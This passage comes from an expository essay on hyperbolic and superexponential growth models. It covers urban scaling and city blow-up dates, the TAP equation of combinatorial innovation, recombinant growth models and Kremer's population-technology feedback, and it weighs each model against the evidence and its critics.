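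Without the maintenance term, this would be the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of β − 1 = 0.15. A 5 percent growth rate would then put the blow-up 133 years away. Maintenance makes the blow-up come sooner because it makes the surplus more sensitive to income. When half of all income goes to maintenance, a 1 percent rise in income per person raises the surplus per person by 2 percent.

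Bettencourt and colleagues estimate about 50 years for a city of a million, using a shorter formula that holds when maintenance takes only a small part of income. The formula also omits a factor of R/Y0, which amounts to assuming that a city of one person exactly covers its maintenance. Under that assumption, their estimate matches β = 1.1, for which the full formula gives 58 years.

### Innovations as resets

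Bettencourt and colleagues expect any city to run short of resources before it could reach its blow-up date. To keep growing, the city must change its circumstances through a major innovation, which they describe as resetting the starting population and the constants in the equation. A new cycle then begins with its own blow-up date, and the city needs another innovation before then.

The intervals shrink because each cycle starts with a larger city. When income is far above maintenance, the available time t* is proportional to N^(1−β). At β = 1.15, doubling the starting population cuts t* by 10 percent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 29 percent. In the example above, where maintenance is not negligible, one doubling cuts it by 14 percent, from 92 years to 80.

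However, growth alone does not change a city's blow-up date. The third city in the table reaches 2 million people after 12.6 years, and the 80 years it then has left end on the same date as the original 92. Only a change in Y0, R or E can move that date, and some innovations bring it closer. An innovation that only makes the city more productive raises Y0, so the city grows faster and blows up sooner. To postpone the date, an innovation must come with a higher cost of maintaining or adding residents, or with lower income at a given size.

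Suppose the city reaches 8 million people in year 32. Its income is 2.73 times maintenance, and it has 61 years left before blow-up. An innovation then brings a more expensive way of life, which reduces the ratio to 2.3. The city now has 76 years left, and its blow-up date moves from year 92 to year 108. The second interval is shorter than the first, as the theory requires. But if the ratio had fallen back to 2, the second interval would also have been 92 years, as would every later one under the same rule. The acceleration therefore depends on the assumption that resets never fully offset the effect of size. Bettencourt and colleagues in effect make this assumption when they let the starting population vary from cycle to cycle and leave the other constants out of the comparison.

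Their main evidence for the cycles is the history of New York City, where population growth accelerated in successively shorter periods separated by brief slowdowns. They estimated a blow-up date for each period and compared it with the population at the start of that period. Their formula fits well with β = 1.09, the bottom of the interval they found for US wages. The slowdowns also match the model, since growth must slow at a reset for the blow-up date to move back. But this is a single city, and the fit depends on where the periods are divided. Waves of immigration could also produce surges and pauses without any innovation cycle.

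West brought the argument to a wider audience in his 2017 book *Scale*. *The one scale that rules them all*, a review of the book in *Physics World*, summarises the argument much as the 2007 paper does, saying that growth towards infinity would need infinite resources, that a major shift in technology resets the system, and that such shifts must come ever faster. *An intriguing take on complexity*, the review in *Physics Today*, notes that West also draws on Johansen and Sornette's singular fits to world population.

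In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification, West was gloomier, saying that innovation only postpones the problem and that the rising pace of life "eventually leads to a socioeconomic heart attack". West also said that replacing fossil fuels would help greatly but would leave the underlying social feedback in place. This differs from the 2007 argument, because a new source of energy could in principle end a shortage of resources but would not remove a limit on how fast people can adapt. The growth equation includes neither a resource limit nor a limit on adaptation.

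### Collapse and limited resources

When income exceeds maintenance and β is above 1, the solution of the equation keeps rising until t*, so the city's population moves further above the threshold below which it would shrink. In the example with a million people, that threshold is about 9,800. For the city to start shrinking at its present size, its income per person would have to halve or its maintenance costs double.

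The growth equation used by Bettencourt and colleagues does not explain how a growing city would start to shrink. They add the assumption that resources are limited in practice, so unchecked growth pushes the city into the regime where it shrinks. They write that the collapse in their chart happens "when resources are scarce", but the chart shows what the equation gives once income is already too low.

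Limited resources can lead to stagnation instead of collapse. Suppose that a city's total income rises as before until it hits a fixed ceiling and stays there. The surplus for growth then shrinks as the population rises, and the city levels off at the number of people that the ceiling can support. The population falls only if income drops, for example because the city has exhausted a resource it depended on, or if maintenance costs rise. The fall can also be slow. In the last column of the table, where income is 10 percent too low, the city takes 99 years to lose half its people.

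### City boundaries and statistical methods

The model has a blow-up date only if β is above 1, and the date depends heavily on how far above 1 it is. With income at twice maintenance, the blow-up is 107 years away for the 2007 paper's German output exponent, 1.13, and 53 years away for its EU exponent, 1.26. With an exponent of 1.01, it is 1,386 years away.

The measured exponent can depend on where researchers draw the edge of a city. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015) assembled cities in England and Wales from small statistical areas, varying how dense an area had to be, and how many commuters it had to exchange with the core, to count as part of a city. Most indicators were proportional to population whichever boundary they used. The exponents for the others varied with the boundary, and some could be above or below 1. The physicist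 Marc Barthelemy, who describes this work in *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), considers the exact value unimportant but thinks that whether it is above or below 1 should not depend strongly on how a city is defined.

French cities show the same problem. Goff reports in *Urban Scaling* (2026) that Cottineau and colleagues tried about 5,000 definitions of a city, combining thresholds for density, commuting and population. The exponent for city area ranged from 0.33 to 1.29. Road area grew more slowly than population under narrow definitions and faster under broad ones.

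Defenders of urban scaling reply that some boundaries are better than others. If the theory is about people interacting, a city should be the area within which they regularly do so, which is why the 2007 paper used labour markets. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) discuss the choice of units and conclude that a large body of evidence still rules out treating city totals as proportional to size. The argument about boundaries explains why an arbitrary density cut-off might hide a real effect, but it is weaker against the English and Welsh results, because Arcaute and colleagues also varied the commuting threshold.

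The usual way to estimate the exponent is to fit a line to the logarithms of the data, assuming that cities scatter around the line in the same bell-shaped way at every size. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) tested several alternatives to this assumption on 15 datasets and found that the estimated exponent is sensitive to the choice. According to Goff, the usual assumption was not the best fit for any of the datasets. Some alternatives give most weight to the many small cities, others to the few large cities where most people live.

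Leitão and colleagues' results support some of Bettencourt and colleagues' 2007 findings. Economic output in the United States and Brazil rose faster than population under every method. Patents in the United Kingdom and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were roughly proportional to population. AIDS cases in Brazil rose more slowly than population, whereas Bettencourt and colleagues had found an exponent of 1.23 for AIDS cases in the United States. *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data* (2025) also found output rising faster than population among Brazil's largest cities. Barthelemy disagrees even about US output, because *Tomography of scaling* (2019) found that a proportional line also fits the 2010 figures for US metropolitan areas well, with one fewer constant. Barthelemy would therefore treat many social and economic indicators as proportional to population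 until the evidence requires otherwise. Leitão and colleagues compared the alternatives formally, so the case for an exponent above 1 is strongest for US and Brazilian output and much weaker as a universal law.

Even a reliable exponent may overstate what an extra resident adds. Productive places attract people, and skilled workers may prefer dense cities, so part of the link between size and income runs in the other direction. Goff cites a study of French wages by Combes and colleagues, in which a simple comparison showed wages rising by about 0.05 percent for each 1 percent increase in density. After the researchers allowed for where workers choose to live, reverse causation and effects from neighbouring areas, the figure fell to 0.02 percent. Density is not the same as population, but if the corresponding exponent for city income were 1.02, the blow-up date in the example would be about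 690 years away.

### Comparing cities and following one city

An equation for the growth of one city also requires that the city follow the line that researchers fit to many cities at one date. A town of 100,000 that grew to a million would have to become like today's cities of a million. This need not happen, because differences between cities at one date do not necessarily show how any one city changes as it grows.

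*From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2018) found that traffic delays seemed to follow a scaling law when data from many cities and years were combined, but individual cities followed different paths that depended on their history. Goff describes a similar result by the sociologist Marc Keuschnigg for wages in 73 Swedish labour markets between 1990 and 2012. Average wages were 9.4 percent higher in a market twice as large, much as the 2007 paper would suggest, but population growth did not predict wage growth over time except in the largest markets.

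Bettencourt and others replied in 2020 that the path of a single city mixes the effect of its size with changes that affect every city, such as national wage growth. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) state the argument simply in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*. If the constant Y0 grows at a rate η everywhere and a city's population grows at a rate γ, the exponent measured over time is about β + η/γ. Suppose β is 1.15 and wages per person rise by 2 percent a year in every city for reasons unrelated to size. A city growing by 1 percent will then seem to have an exponent of 3.15, and one growing by 0.1 percent an exponent of 21.15. On this view, the odd exponents of individual cities are not evidence against scaling, because they mostly reflect the national trend.

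Marquis and Barthelemy studied how total wages scaled with population in 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13 throughout, but the exponent within individual cities averaged 4 to 5 and varied widely. They also studied built-up area in 19 cities. Each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population, sometimes with a change in density along the way, but comparing the cities with each other gave exponents of only 0.5 to 0.7 because their densities differed. They conclude that the exponent across cities results from many different histories and should not be used to make forecasts for any one city.

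The formula from 2020 could account for the wage result if wages per person rose three or four times as fast as population for reasons unrelated to city size. Marquis and Barthelemy object that such a translation between the exponent over time and the exponent across cities is purely formal. The two coincide only if incomes per person are not rising over time, the exponent across cities is constant and individual deviations are negligible, which is rarely true. Data on more than 5,000 Brazilian cities give some support to each side. After researchers removed the national trend, the exponents over time gathered around the exponent across cities for output but not for the length of water networks.

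The dispute leaves open whether the national trend hides a size effect, but either way, the growth equation's assumption that Y0 is constant is a problem. If Y0 rises steadily everywhere while maintenance costs stay fixed, a city's growth accelerates even at β = 1. That growth is superexponential but has no blow-up date, as in Kurzweil's model of knowledge and computing. Accelerating growth in a city is therefore poor evidence that β is above 1.

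### Do larger cities grow faster?

The growth equation can also be checked more directly. If the constants are the same everywhere and β is above 1, larger cities should grow faster than smaller ones, and their advantage should widen as they grow. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2025) examined this with satellite-based data on cities in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and US census records going back to 1850. Dirk Helbing co-wrote both this paper and the 2007 one.

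In less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million people grew 7.3 percent faster than the national average for cities, or about 1.07 times the average rate. In more urbanised countries, they grew at the average rate. The United States and South Korea both moved from the first pattern towards the second as they urbanised. The equation gives a growth rate independent of size when β = 1, so the feedback from size to growth seems to fade in the very countries with the biggest urban economies.

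The test may somewhat understate the growth of large cities, because Musso and colleagues defined cities as continuous built-up or dense areas, which can separate a core from its commuter towns. They also did not establish why the advantage fades, though they list slowing migration from the countryside, congestion and housing costs among the possible causes. The 2007 equation does not account for limits on migration, since it assumes that a city with enough income always finds new residents. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review of the field, similarly criticizes the scaling approach for ignoring the relationships between cities. When most people already live in cities, cities must increasingly draw new residents from one another.

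Congestion and housing affect a different part of the equation, the cost of maintaining each resident. The 2007 model assumes this cost is the same in a village as in a metropolis, although the paper itself reports that housing costs per person rise with city size. Bettencourt's own theory of 2013, as Goff describes it, includes costs that eventually outgrow the benefits of interaction and so limit the size of a city. Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, considers a city whose total benefits rise with one power of population, β, and whose total costs rise with a larger power, γ. Even when both exponents are above 1, net benefit per person peaks first as the city grows, then total net benefit peaks, and finally costs cancel benefits. The ratios between these three sizes depend only on the exponents. With β = 1.15 and γ = 1.25, if net benefit per person peaks at 100,000 people,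 total net benefit peaks at 7.2 million and the break-even size is 16.5 million.

Sarkar compared 102 Australian urban areas and found that average rent per renting household and average commuting distance rose faster with city size than average employee income. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between the exponents for total rent and total income was statistically inconclusive and rent is also income for landlords.

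Sarkar's framework compares cities of different sizes and does not describe growth over time. But if its costs replace the fixed maintenance term in the 2007 equation, the equation no longer has a blow-up date. The city levels off where costs equal income, although income per person keeps rising with size. That limit may still be very high. If income scales with an exponent of 1.15, a city of a million people whose income is twice its costs would level off at about a billion people with a cost exponent of 1.25, and at 32 million with one of 1.35.

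## Recombination of technologies and the adjacent possible

In the city model, a growing city needs innovations, but nothing in the equation produces them. Theories of recombination try to explain where innovations come from. If people make new things by combining old ones, every invention becomes an ingredient for later inventions, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ingredients.

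### Technologies made of technologies

W. Brian Arthur developed this idea in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). In Arthur's account, every technology is a combination of components, and each component may itself be a technology with its own components. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, describe Arthur's parallel with biology, in which new technologies inherit components from earlier ones much as organisms inherit traits from earlier species. Inventors also put natural phenomena to use for the first time, as they did with magnetic resonance imaging, and these phenomena then become material for further combinations.

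In 1996, the biologist Stuart Kauffman used "adjacent possible" for the molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction away from those that do, as *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) recounts. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) applies the term to ideas, genomes and products as well. In this broader sense, the adjacent possible is the set of things that people or nature can make next by combining or changing what already exists. In an example from ProSocial World (2025), hafted axes were in the adjacent possible hundreds of thousands of years ago, but trains were not. The steam engine later made locomotives possible, which in turn made trains possible.

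When someone builds a technology in the adjacent possible, it makes further technologies possible. *Biocosmology* (2022), co-written by Kauffman, argues that nobody can state in advance what the next step will be. A model can therefore at most count the possibilities, not name them.

### The TAP equation

The TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible, does the counting. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

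M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i), summed from i = 2 to M(t).

- M(t) is the number of different kinds of goods at step t. A million identical bicycles count as one.
- μ is the obsolescence rate, the share of existing kinds that disappear in each step.
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M(t). Four goods give six pairs, four triples and one set of four.
- α_i is the share of combinations of i goods that yield a new good in a step. Modellers usually make it smaller for larger i, because merging many things is harder than merging two.

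If α_i = α for every i, the sum equals α(2^M − M − 1). A collection of M goods has 2^M subsets, and the formula leaves out the empty one and the M subsets with a single good.

In the most extreme case, every combination succeeds (α = 1) and nothing becomes obsolete. Two goods have one combination, which brings the total to three. Three goods have three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. Seven goods have 120 combinations, which brings the total to 127. The next step gives about 10^38 goods, and the step after that gives a number with more than 10^37 digits.

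Part of this growth is double counting, because the equation combines A with B again at every step and counts the result as new. Cortês and colleagues correct this for α = 1 and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17 at successive steps, which is almost as explosive.

When one combination in a hundred succeeds (α = 0.01), two goods produce a hundredth of a new good in the first step. The equation allows fractions, so it can be calculated one step at a time.

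| Step | Kinds of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 75 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 8.1 |
| 81 | 10.6 |
| 82 | 26 |
| 83 | several hundred thousand |
| 84 | a number with more than 100,000 digits |

Cortês and colleagues, who count the starting point as a step, put the blow-up at step 85. For most of that time the number of goods hardly changes. This plateau ends abruptly because each additional good at least doubles the number of combinations, which cuts the wait for the next good by at least half. At the starting rate the first new good takes 100 steps. If each later wait were exactly half the one before, infinitely many goods would arrive within 200 steps. The actual waits shrink faster, because the third good raises the number of combinations from one to four.

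Like the annual example earlier, the stepwise equation never reaches infinity, but a continuous version does after about 78 steps' worth of time. Near the end, its slope is proportional to 2^M, so it behaves like dA/dt = e^A, whose solution approaches infinity more slowly than any hyperbola. With a thousandth of a step to go, it has only about 17 goods. The table's astronomical numbers appear because the stepwise version lags behind, runs past the point where the continuous version reaches infinity, and then applies an enormous growth rate over each whole step. Both versions give the same plateau and the same time for its end, but different growth afterward.

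Making large combinations harder delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Starting from two goods and α = 1, the explosion comes after 144 steps if each extra component divides the success rate by 100, and after 1,392 steps if each divides it by 1,000.

### Why obsolescence cannot hold the balance

With two goods and α = 0.01, combination adds 0.01 of a good in the first step, and obsolescence removes 2μ. These are equal at μ = 0.005, the critical obsolescence rate. The number of goods shrinks towards zero above this rate and eventually explodes below it.

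At an obsolescence rate of exactly 0.005, the number of goods stays at two only if nothing disturbs it. If it rises to 2.1, combination adds 0.0119 per step and obsolescence removes 0.0105, so the number keeps rising. If it falls to 1.9, combination adds 0.0083 and obsolescence removes 0.0095, so it keeps falling. Any departure from two widens because losses grow in proportion to the number of goods, while gains grow much faster.

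The simulations by Cortês and colleagues show how little a finely tuned obsolescence rate achieves.

| Obsolescence rate | Steps until blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never; the goods die out |

Near the critical rate, coming ten times closer to it adds only about 180 steps, because a small departure from the balance grows by about 1.3 percent per step.

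The critical rate also rises with the number of goods. At α = 0.01 it is 0.5 percent for two goods but more than 100 percent for ten. An obsolescence rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so no rate of loss can stop growth once there are ten goods. Under the TAP equation, a collection therefore collapses only if it starts below the threshold. As in the city model, growth carries the system away from the threshold, so a growing economy would start to shrink only if α or μ changed. The equation has no stable plateau either, so stagnation would also have to come from something it leaves out.

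### Invention at random

The number of goods in an economy is a whole number, and inventions arrive at unpredictable times. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) therefore built a random model in continuous time in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*. In any short interval, each subset of the existing goods has a small chance of producing one new good, and each good has a small chance of disappearing.

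Their first theorem covers the case without losses. If combinations of at least two goods can succeed, the number of goods is certain to reach infinity in finite time, and the average time is finite. The average wait for the next good is one divided by the rate at which the existing goods produce new ones, so the average time to reach infinity is finite if these waits have a finite sum. Suppose that only pairs can combine and that each pair produces a new good once per unit of time on average. Two goods make one pair, three make three, four make six, and five make ten. The average waits are then 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, which add up to 2. If people could only modify single goods, the waits would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have no finite sum, and the number of goods would grow exponentially.

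Pairs of goods are therefore enough to produce a blow-up date, without the huge numbers of larger combinations. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods, which corresponds to a feedback exponent ε of 1. The blow-up result assumes that the rate of invention keeps pace with the number of pairs.

Steel and colleagues calculate an example that starts with ten goods, where each further component makes success a hundred times rarer. The average time to explosion is 241.73, with a standard deviation of 12.26. Ten simulated runs that allowed at most four components took about 250 steps to reach 5,000 goods.

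Their second theorem allows goods to be lost. The number of goods is then certain either to explode or to fall to zero, and the average time until this happens is finite. In ten simulated runs with a loss rate of 1 percent per step, seven exploded and three died out. Runs that reached around 100 goods exploded soon afterward, but before that point either outcome was possible. A larger starting stock makes dying out much less likely. If a single good is twice as likely to give rise to a new one as to disappear, the chance of dying out is at most one half with one starting good and at most one in 1,024 with ten.

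### Two thousand years of GDP

The long plateau and sudden rise resemble economic history. Before the Industrial Revolution, world output per person fluctuated between about 450 and 700 dollars, at 1990 prices. By 2008 it was above 7,600. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues argue in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) that one unchanging process could have produced both the plateau and the rise.

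The model uses the number of kinds of goods, M, as the level of technology in a standard formula for output, Y = M K^(1/3) L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is population. Each year, a quarter of output goes into new capital and 6 percent of existing capital wears out. Population comes from historical estimates. M follows a version of the TAP equation that includes modifications of single goods, limits combinations to four goods and has no separate term for obsolescence. The model starts with 50 or 88 goods in AD 1, and the remaining values were chosen to give a reasonable fit to world output up to 2015.

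Koppl and colleagues call their explanation "deflationary" because it undercuts rival theories. Scholars have traced the Industrial Revolution to capitalist exploitation, Calvinism, the institutions that followed England's revolution of 1688 and a new respect for commerce, among other causes. Koppl and colleagues argue instead that people had been tinkering and recombining in the same way for at least 200,000 years, that a takeoff was bound to come, and that it came in England around 1800 largely by accident. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the argument, adds data on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010 and describes the takeoff as inevitable once the process had begun.

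The GDP fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the historical data that go into the model already contain part of the sudden rise it is meant to explain. World population rose more than fortyfold between AD 1 and 2015, and in the formula this growth alone multiplies output about twelvefold, even without extra capital.

The timing of the explosion also comes from the choice of parameters. With the printed values and 50 initial goods, the equation adds 0.28 of a good in the first step and explodes after roughly 60 steps, which is too soon if a step is a year. To match history, each step would have to last about 30 years, or the success rate would have to be about 30 times lower. Koppl and colleagues scale the horizontal axis to 2,015 years without giving the length of a step.

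The economist Arthur Diamond (2026) similarly criticizes the fit in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calling the TAP equation a curve-fitting exercise whose values were picked because they reproduce the curve, with no independent evidence for them. One example is the limit of four components, since even a pencil has five basic parts: cedar, paint, graphite, a brass ring and an eraser.

The pencil is not a strong counterexample, because in the model people could first make an intermediate good from some of the parts and then add the rest. Whether the limit matters depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as combinations get larger. The limit makes little difference in the example by Steel and colleagues, but it is indispensable in the 2018 model. There, the chance of success falls so slowly that, without the limit, 50 goods would produce about 30 million new ones in the first step, and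 the plateau would vanish. Diamond is right about the historical fit, but the TAP equation in general does not need such a limit to produce a plateau.

Patent citations test a different prediction from the simulations by Steel and colleagues, that most goods have few descendants and a few have very many, with counts that roughly follow a power law. Citations to earlier patents are similarly uneven. Diamond objects that citations also depend on legal requirements, search technology and patent examiners, who add about 40 percent of them. An uneven distribution of descendants is also compatible with many growth paths, so even a perfect match would not show that invention is heading for a blow-up date.

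### Inventors and institutions

Diamond mainly objects that the TAP equation leaves out the people who invent things and bring them to market. Its success rates are fixed, so nothing inventors, entrepreneurs or governments do can change them. Diamond cites QuikClot, a product used to stop severe bleeding. Its inventor, Frank Hursey, had given up after failing to interest large companies, and it reached the market only when the entrepreneur Bart Gullong joined him.

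In the year 1000 China had more technology to recombine than England, and many more people, yet the Industrial Revolution began in England. North and South Korea shared a language, a culture and a stock of technologies until 1945, and have since diverged enormously. Diamond, who credits the Korean example to Bart Wilson, attributes such differences to property rights, the rule of law, light regulation and respect for entrepreneurs. The Korean case is stronger evidence than the Chinese one because the two countries started out so similar. It supports the claim that institutions matter a great deal, but not Diamond's particular list, because the two states differ in almost every institution.

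Koppl and colleagues had answered part of this in 2018. They discuss "grabbing", the seizure of goods by rulers or robbers, and tell a Roman story in which Caesar has the inventor of unbreakable glass killed to protect the value of gold. Grabbing lowers the probability that a combination succeeds, but they argue that even a very low probability eventually leads to a takeoff. The 2023 book, as Diamond quotes it, also concedes that weak property rights thwarted innovation in medieval China, and treats good institutions as a first approximation.

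Under this answer, the takeoff still happens eventually, but the deflationary claim is much weaker. The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the success rate, so halving the rate turns a wait of 2,000 years into one of 4,000. If institutions can change the rate that much, they help explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. The takeoff is also certain only because the 2018 model does not include a separate loss of techniques. Under the second theorem of Steel and colleagues, a society that loses techniques as well as gaining them may die out technologically instead, and a lower success rate makes that more likely. Diamond mentions two historical losses: the Tasmanians' ability to build boats, which they lost after rising seas cut them off from Australia, and the Romans' high-quality concrete, which early medieval builders could no longer make.

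Diamond also doubts that the number of kinds of goods measures technology at all. The assembly line increased output without increasing variety, and one smartphone replaced a telephone, a music player and a camera. The TAP equation also counts every good equally, whether it is a better mop or a rocket to Mars.

### From more combinations to faster growth

Even if inventors do recombine, invention need not speed up with the number of possible combinations, because somebody has to find the useful ones. Felin and Singell, who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, point out that 50 elements have more than a quadrillion combinations. Testing one a minute would take over two billion years. The Wright brothers used a theory of what flight required to decide which combinations to try. In the TAP equation, a combination's chance of success depends only on how many goods it contains, not on which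 goods they are.

With a fixed α, the number of successful attempts in a step grows along with the number of combinations, so either total search effort must grow just as fast or each attempt must take correspondingly less effort. Cortês and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest a future version of the model in which the number of inventors limits the ability to generate and test inventions.

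In Martin Weitzman's growth model, presented in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), new ideas come from pairing old ones, but turning a promising pair into something usable takes resources. While ideas are few, the supply of pairs limits growth. Later there are more pairs than the economy has the resources to develop, and the capacity to develop them limits growth instead.

A simplified version shows why growth then becomes exponential. Suppose an economy with 1,000 ideas has an output of 1,000, spends a tenth of it on developing ideas and pays 5 for each success. It gains 20 ideas a year, or 2 percent, out of 499,500 possible pairs. With 2,000 ideas it has about four times as many pairs but only twice the output, so it gains 40 ideas, again 2 percent. The growth rate now depends on the share of output spent and the cost of an idea, and no longer on the number of pairs.

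The argument assumes that the cost of developing an idea stays constant. If better technology made that cost fall as A^(−ε), where A is the number of ideas, the growth rate would rise as A^ε and the blow-up date would return. Rising costs would slow growth. Recombination alone does not determine whether costs rise or fall.

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) derives exponential growth from the quality of the best combination. In the model, a recipe is a subset of the available ingredients, and people use the best recipe they have found. If the quality of each recipe is random and very good recipes are exponentially rare, the best of K recipes has a quality of about ln K. With 10, 20 and 40 ingredients, there are about a thousand, a million and a trillion possible recipes, and the best has a quality of about 7, 14 and 28. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes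 but only doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, so does the best quality, and income grows exponentially even though the number of recipes grows much faster.

This result depends on how rare excellent recipes are. If their frequency fell off only as a power of quality, extreme successes would be much more common, and the same growth in the number of recipes would make quality grow superexponentially. Quality would still not become infinite in finite time, because 2^N is finite as long as the number of ingredients N is. Jones's argument also lets the number of ingredients grow at a steady rate, whereas in the TAP equation every success immediately becomes an ingredient. The TAP assumption looks less realistic, because few inventions are useful ingredients for almost everything that follows.

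Rediscovery is a smaller problem. The TAP equation counts an invention twice if two inventors arrive at it, which may happen. Villani and Serra (2023), in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, tested the effect of this with a computer program that could cut strings of As and Bs in two or join them in pairs. The program discarded every string that had appeared before, yet the number of distinct strings still grew faster than exponentially, as the TAP equation predicts. Growth levelled off when the program treated the strings as individual objects and used them up in making new ones. Inventors rarely use up an idea by combining it with another, but they do use up time, money and materials.

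The available counts of real inventions look closer to exponential. *Inventive processes in nature* reproduces a chart of US patents by Youn and colleagues, in which the number grows approximately exponentially. The number of distinct combinations of the patent office's technology codes rises in proportion to the number of patents. Inventors have thus kept finding new combinations at a steady rate per patent, without the surge one might expect if the number of possible combinations governed the pace.

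Josef Taalbi's *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (2025) provides similar evidence from roughly a century of data on new products in Sweden. The rate of innovation rose in proportion to the number of past innovations. This corresponds to ε = 0 in the growth equation, or exponential growth, whereas combining pairs at a fixed success rate would give ε near 1.

Both counts have weaknesses. A patent office's rules and staff affect how many patents it grants, and Sweden imports many of the ideas that its firms combine. Villani and Serra also point out that any comparison of the TAP equation with data is difficult because there is no agreed way to decide what counts as a new kind of thing. Exponential data also can't rule out a later blow-up. Cortês and colleagues describe a variant of the equation in which people modify single goods far more often than they combine them,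 and growth is almost perfectly exponential until shortly before the blow-up.

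## Population, researchers and AI in models of idea production

Recombination models count possible inventions but leave out the inventors. In growth economists' models, a workforce produces new ideas, and growth accelerates if those ideas enlarge the workforce fast enough. For most of history, better farming enlarged the workforce by feeding more people, and in models of automated AI research, better software enlarges it.

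### More people, more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. A larger population therefore spreads the effort of each invention over more users, and it also has more potential inventors. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines nonrivalry with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits the number of people the land can support.

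1. Output is Ap^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is A/p^(1−α), which falls as the population rises.
2. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so it settles where income equals that level. Its growth rate is then 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology. Kremer puts 1−α, the share of land in output, at no more than about a third, and at a third population grows three times as fast as technology.
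3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention raises technology by a given proportion. The growth rate of technology is then cp, where c is a constant.
4. Combining the last two steps, the growth rate of population is cp/(1−α).

Population follows the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of 1, so it traces a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a finite date. Living standards never improve, because population growth absorbs every gain in technology.

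World population rose from about 170 million in AD 1 to 900 million in 1800, and its growth rate rose from 0.06 to 0.6 percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion people and the rate was 2 percent. Kremer fitted a line to population and growth rate in 37 periods, starting a million years ago. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the line put growth near zero at zero population, as the model requires. Extended from 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people, the line gives an infinite population 36 years later, in 2026, the same year as von Foerster's date.

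### Regions that the sea separated

The feedback loop between population and technology works across the whole area in which ideas spread, so it does not imply that populous countries grow faster. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer, because Belgians could use technology that others had invented. To see the effect of population, Kremer needed places that ideas from elsewhere could not reach.

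Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. If all of them started with the same technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology when Europeans renewed contact around 1500. The last column gives the population densities calculated from Kremer's equation, with its constant set to match the Old World's density.

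| Region | Land (million km²) | People per 1,000 km², c. 1500 | Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| Americas | 38 | 360 | 56 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 26 | 34 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 18–74 | 31 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 31 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

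The equation fits the order of the regions much better than their densities. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It also needs a constant more than six times as large as the slope of Kremer's line for the world. With Kremer's slope, the density of the Old World would have risen by less than a fifth in 11,500 years, but it rose more than 150-fold. Kremer suggests that estimates of the early population may be too low, that land quality differed, or that the equation is too simple. Large landmasses also offer more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the ranking could reflect that advantage, the effect of having more people, or both.

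The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. The simple model cannot produce this outcome because it assumes that techniques are never lost. If they can be lost, as Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, a small population may die out, much as a small stock of goods does in the TAP equation.

### How richer people broke the loop

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts at once to any gain in technology. His fuller version accounts for the limit on how fast population can grow.

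Suppose that land's share is a third. When technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population growth of 0.3 percent keeps income per person constant. When technology improves by 1 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent to do the same. If it grows by only 2 percent, income per person rises by about a third of a percent a year. Technology keeps accelerating because the population is still growing, so the shortfall in population growth widens and income per person rises faster.

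Above some level of income, people have fewer children. Kremer lists several reasons from earlier research, among them longer education, better-paid work for women, and higher wages, which make time spent on children more expensive. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines. The world's growth rate fell from 2.0 percent in the 1960s to 1.8 percent by the 1980s.

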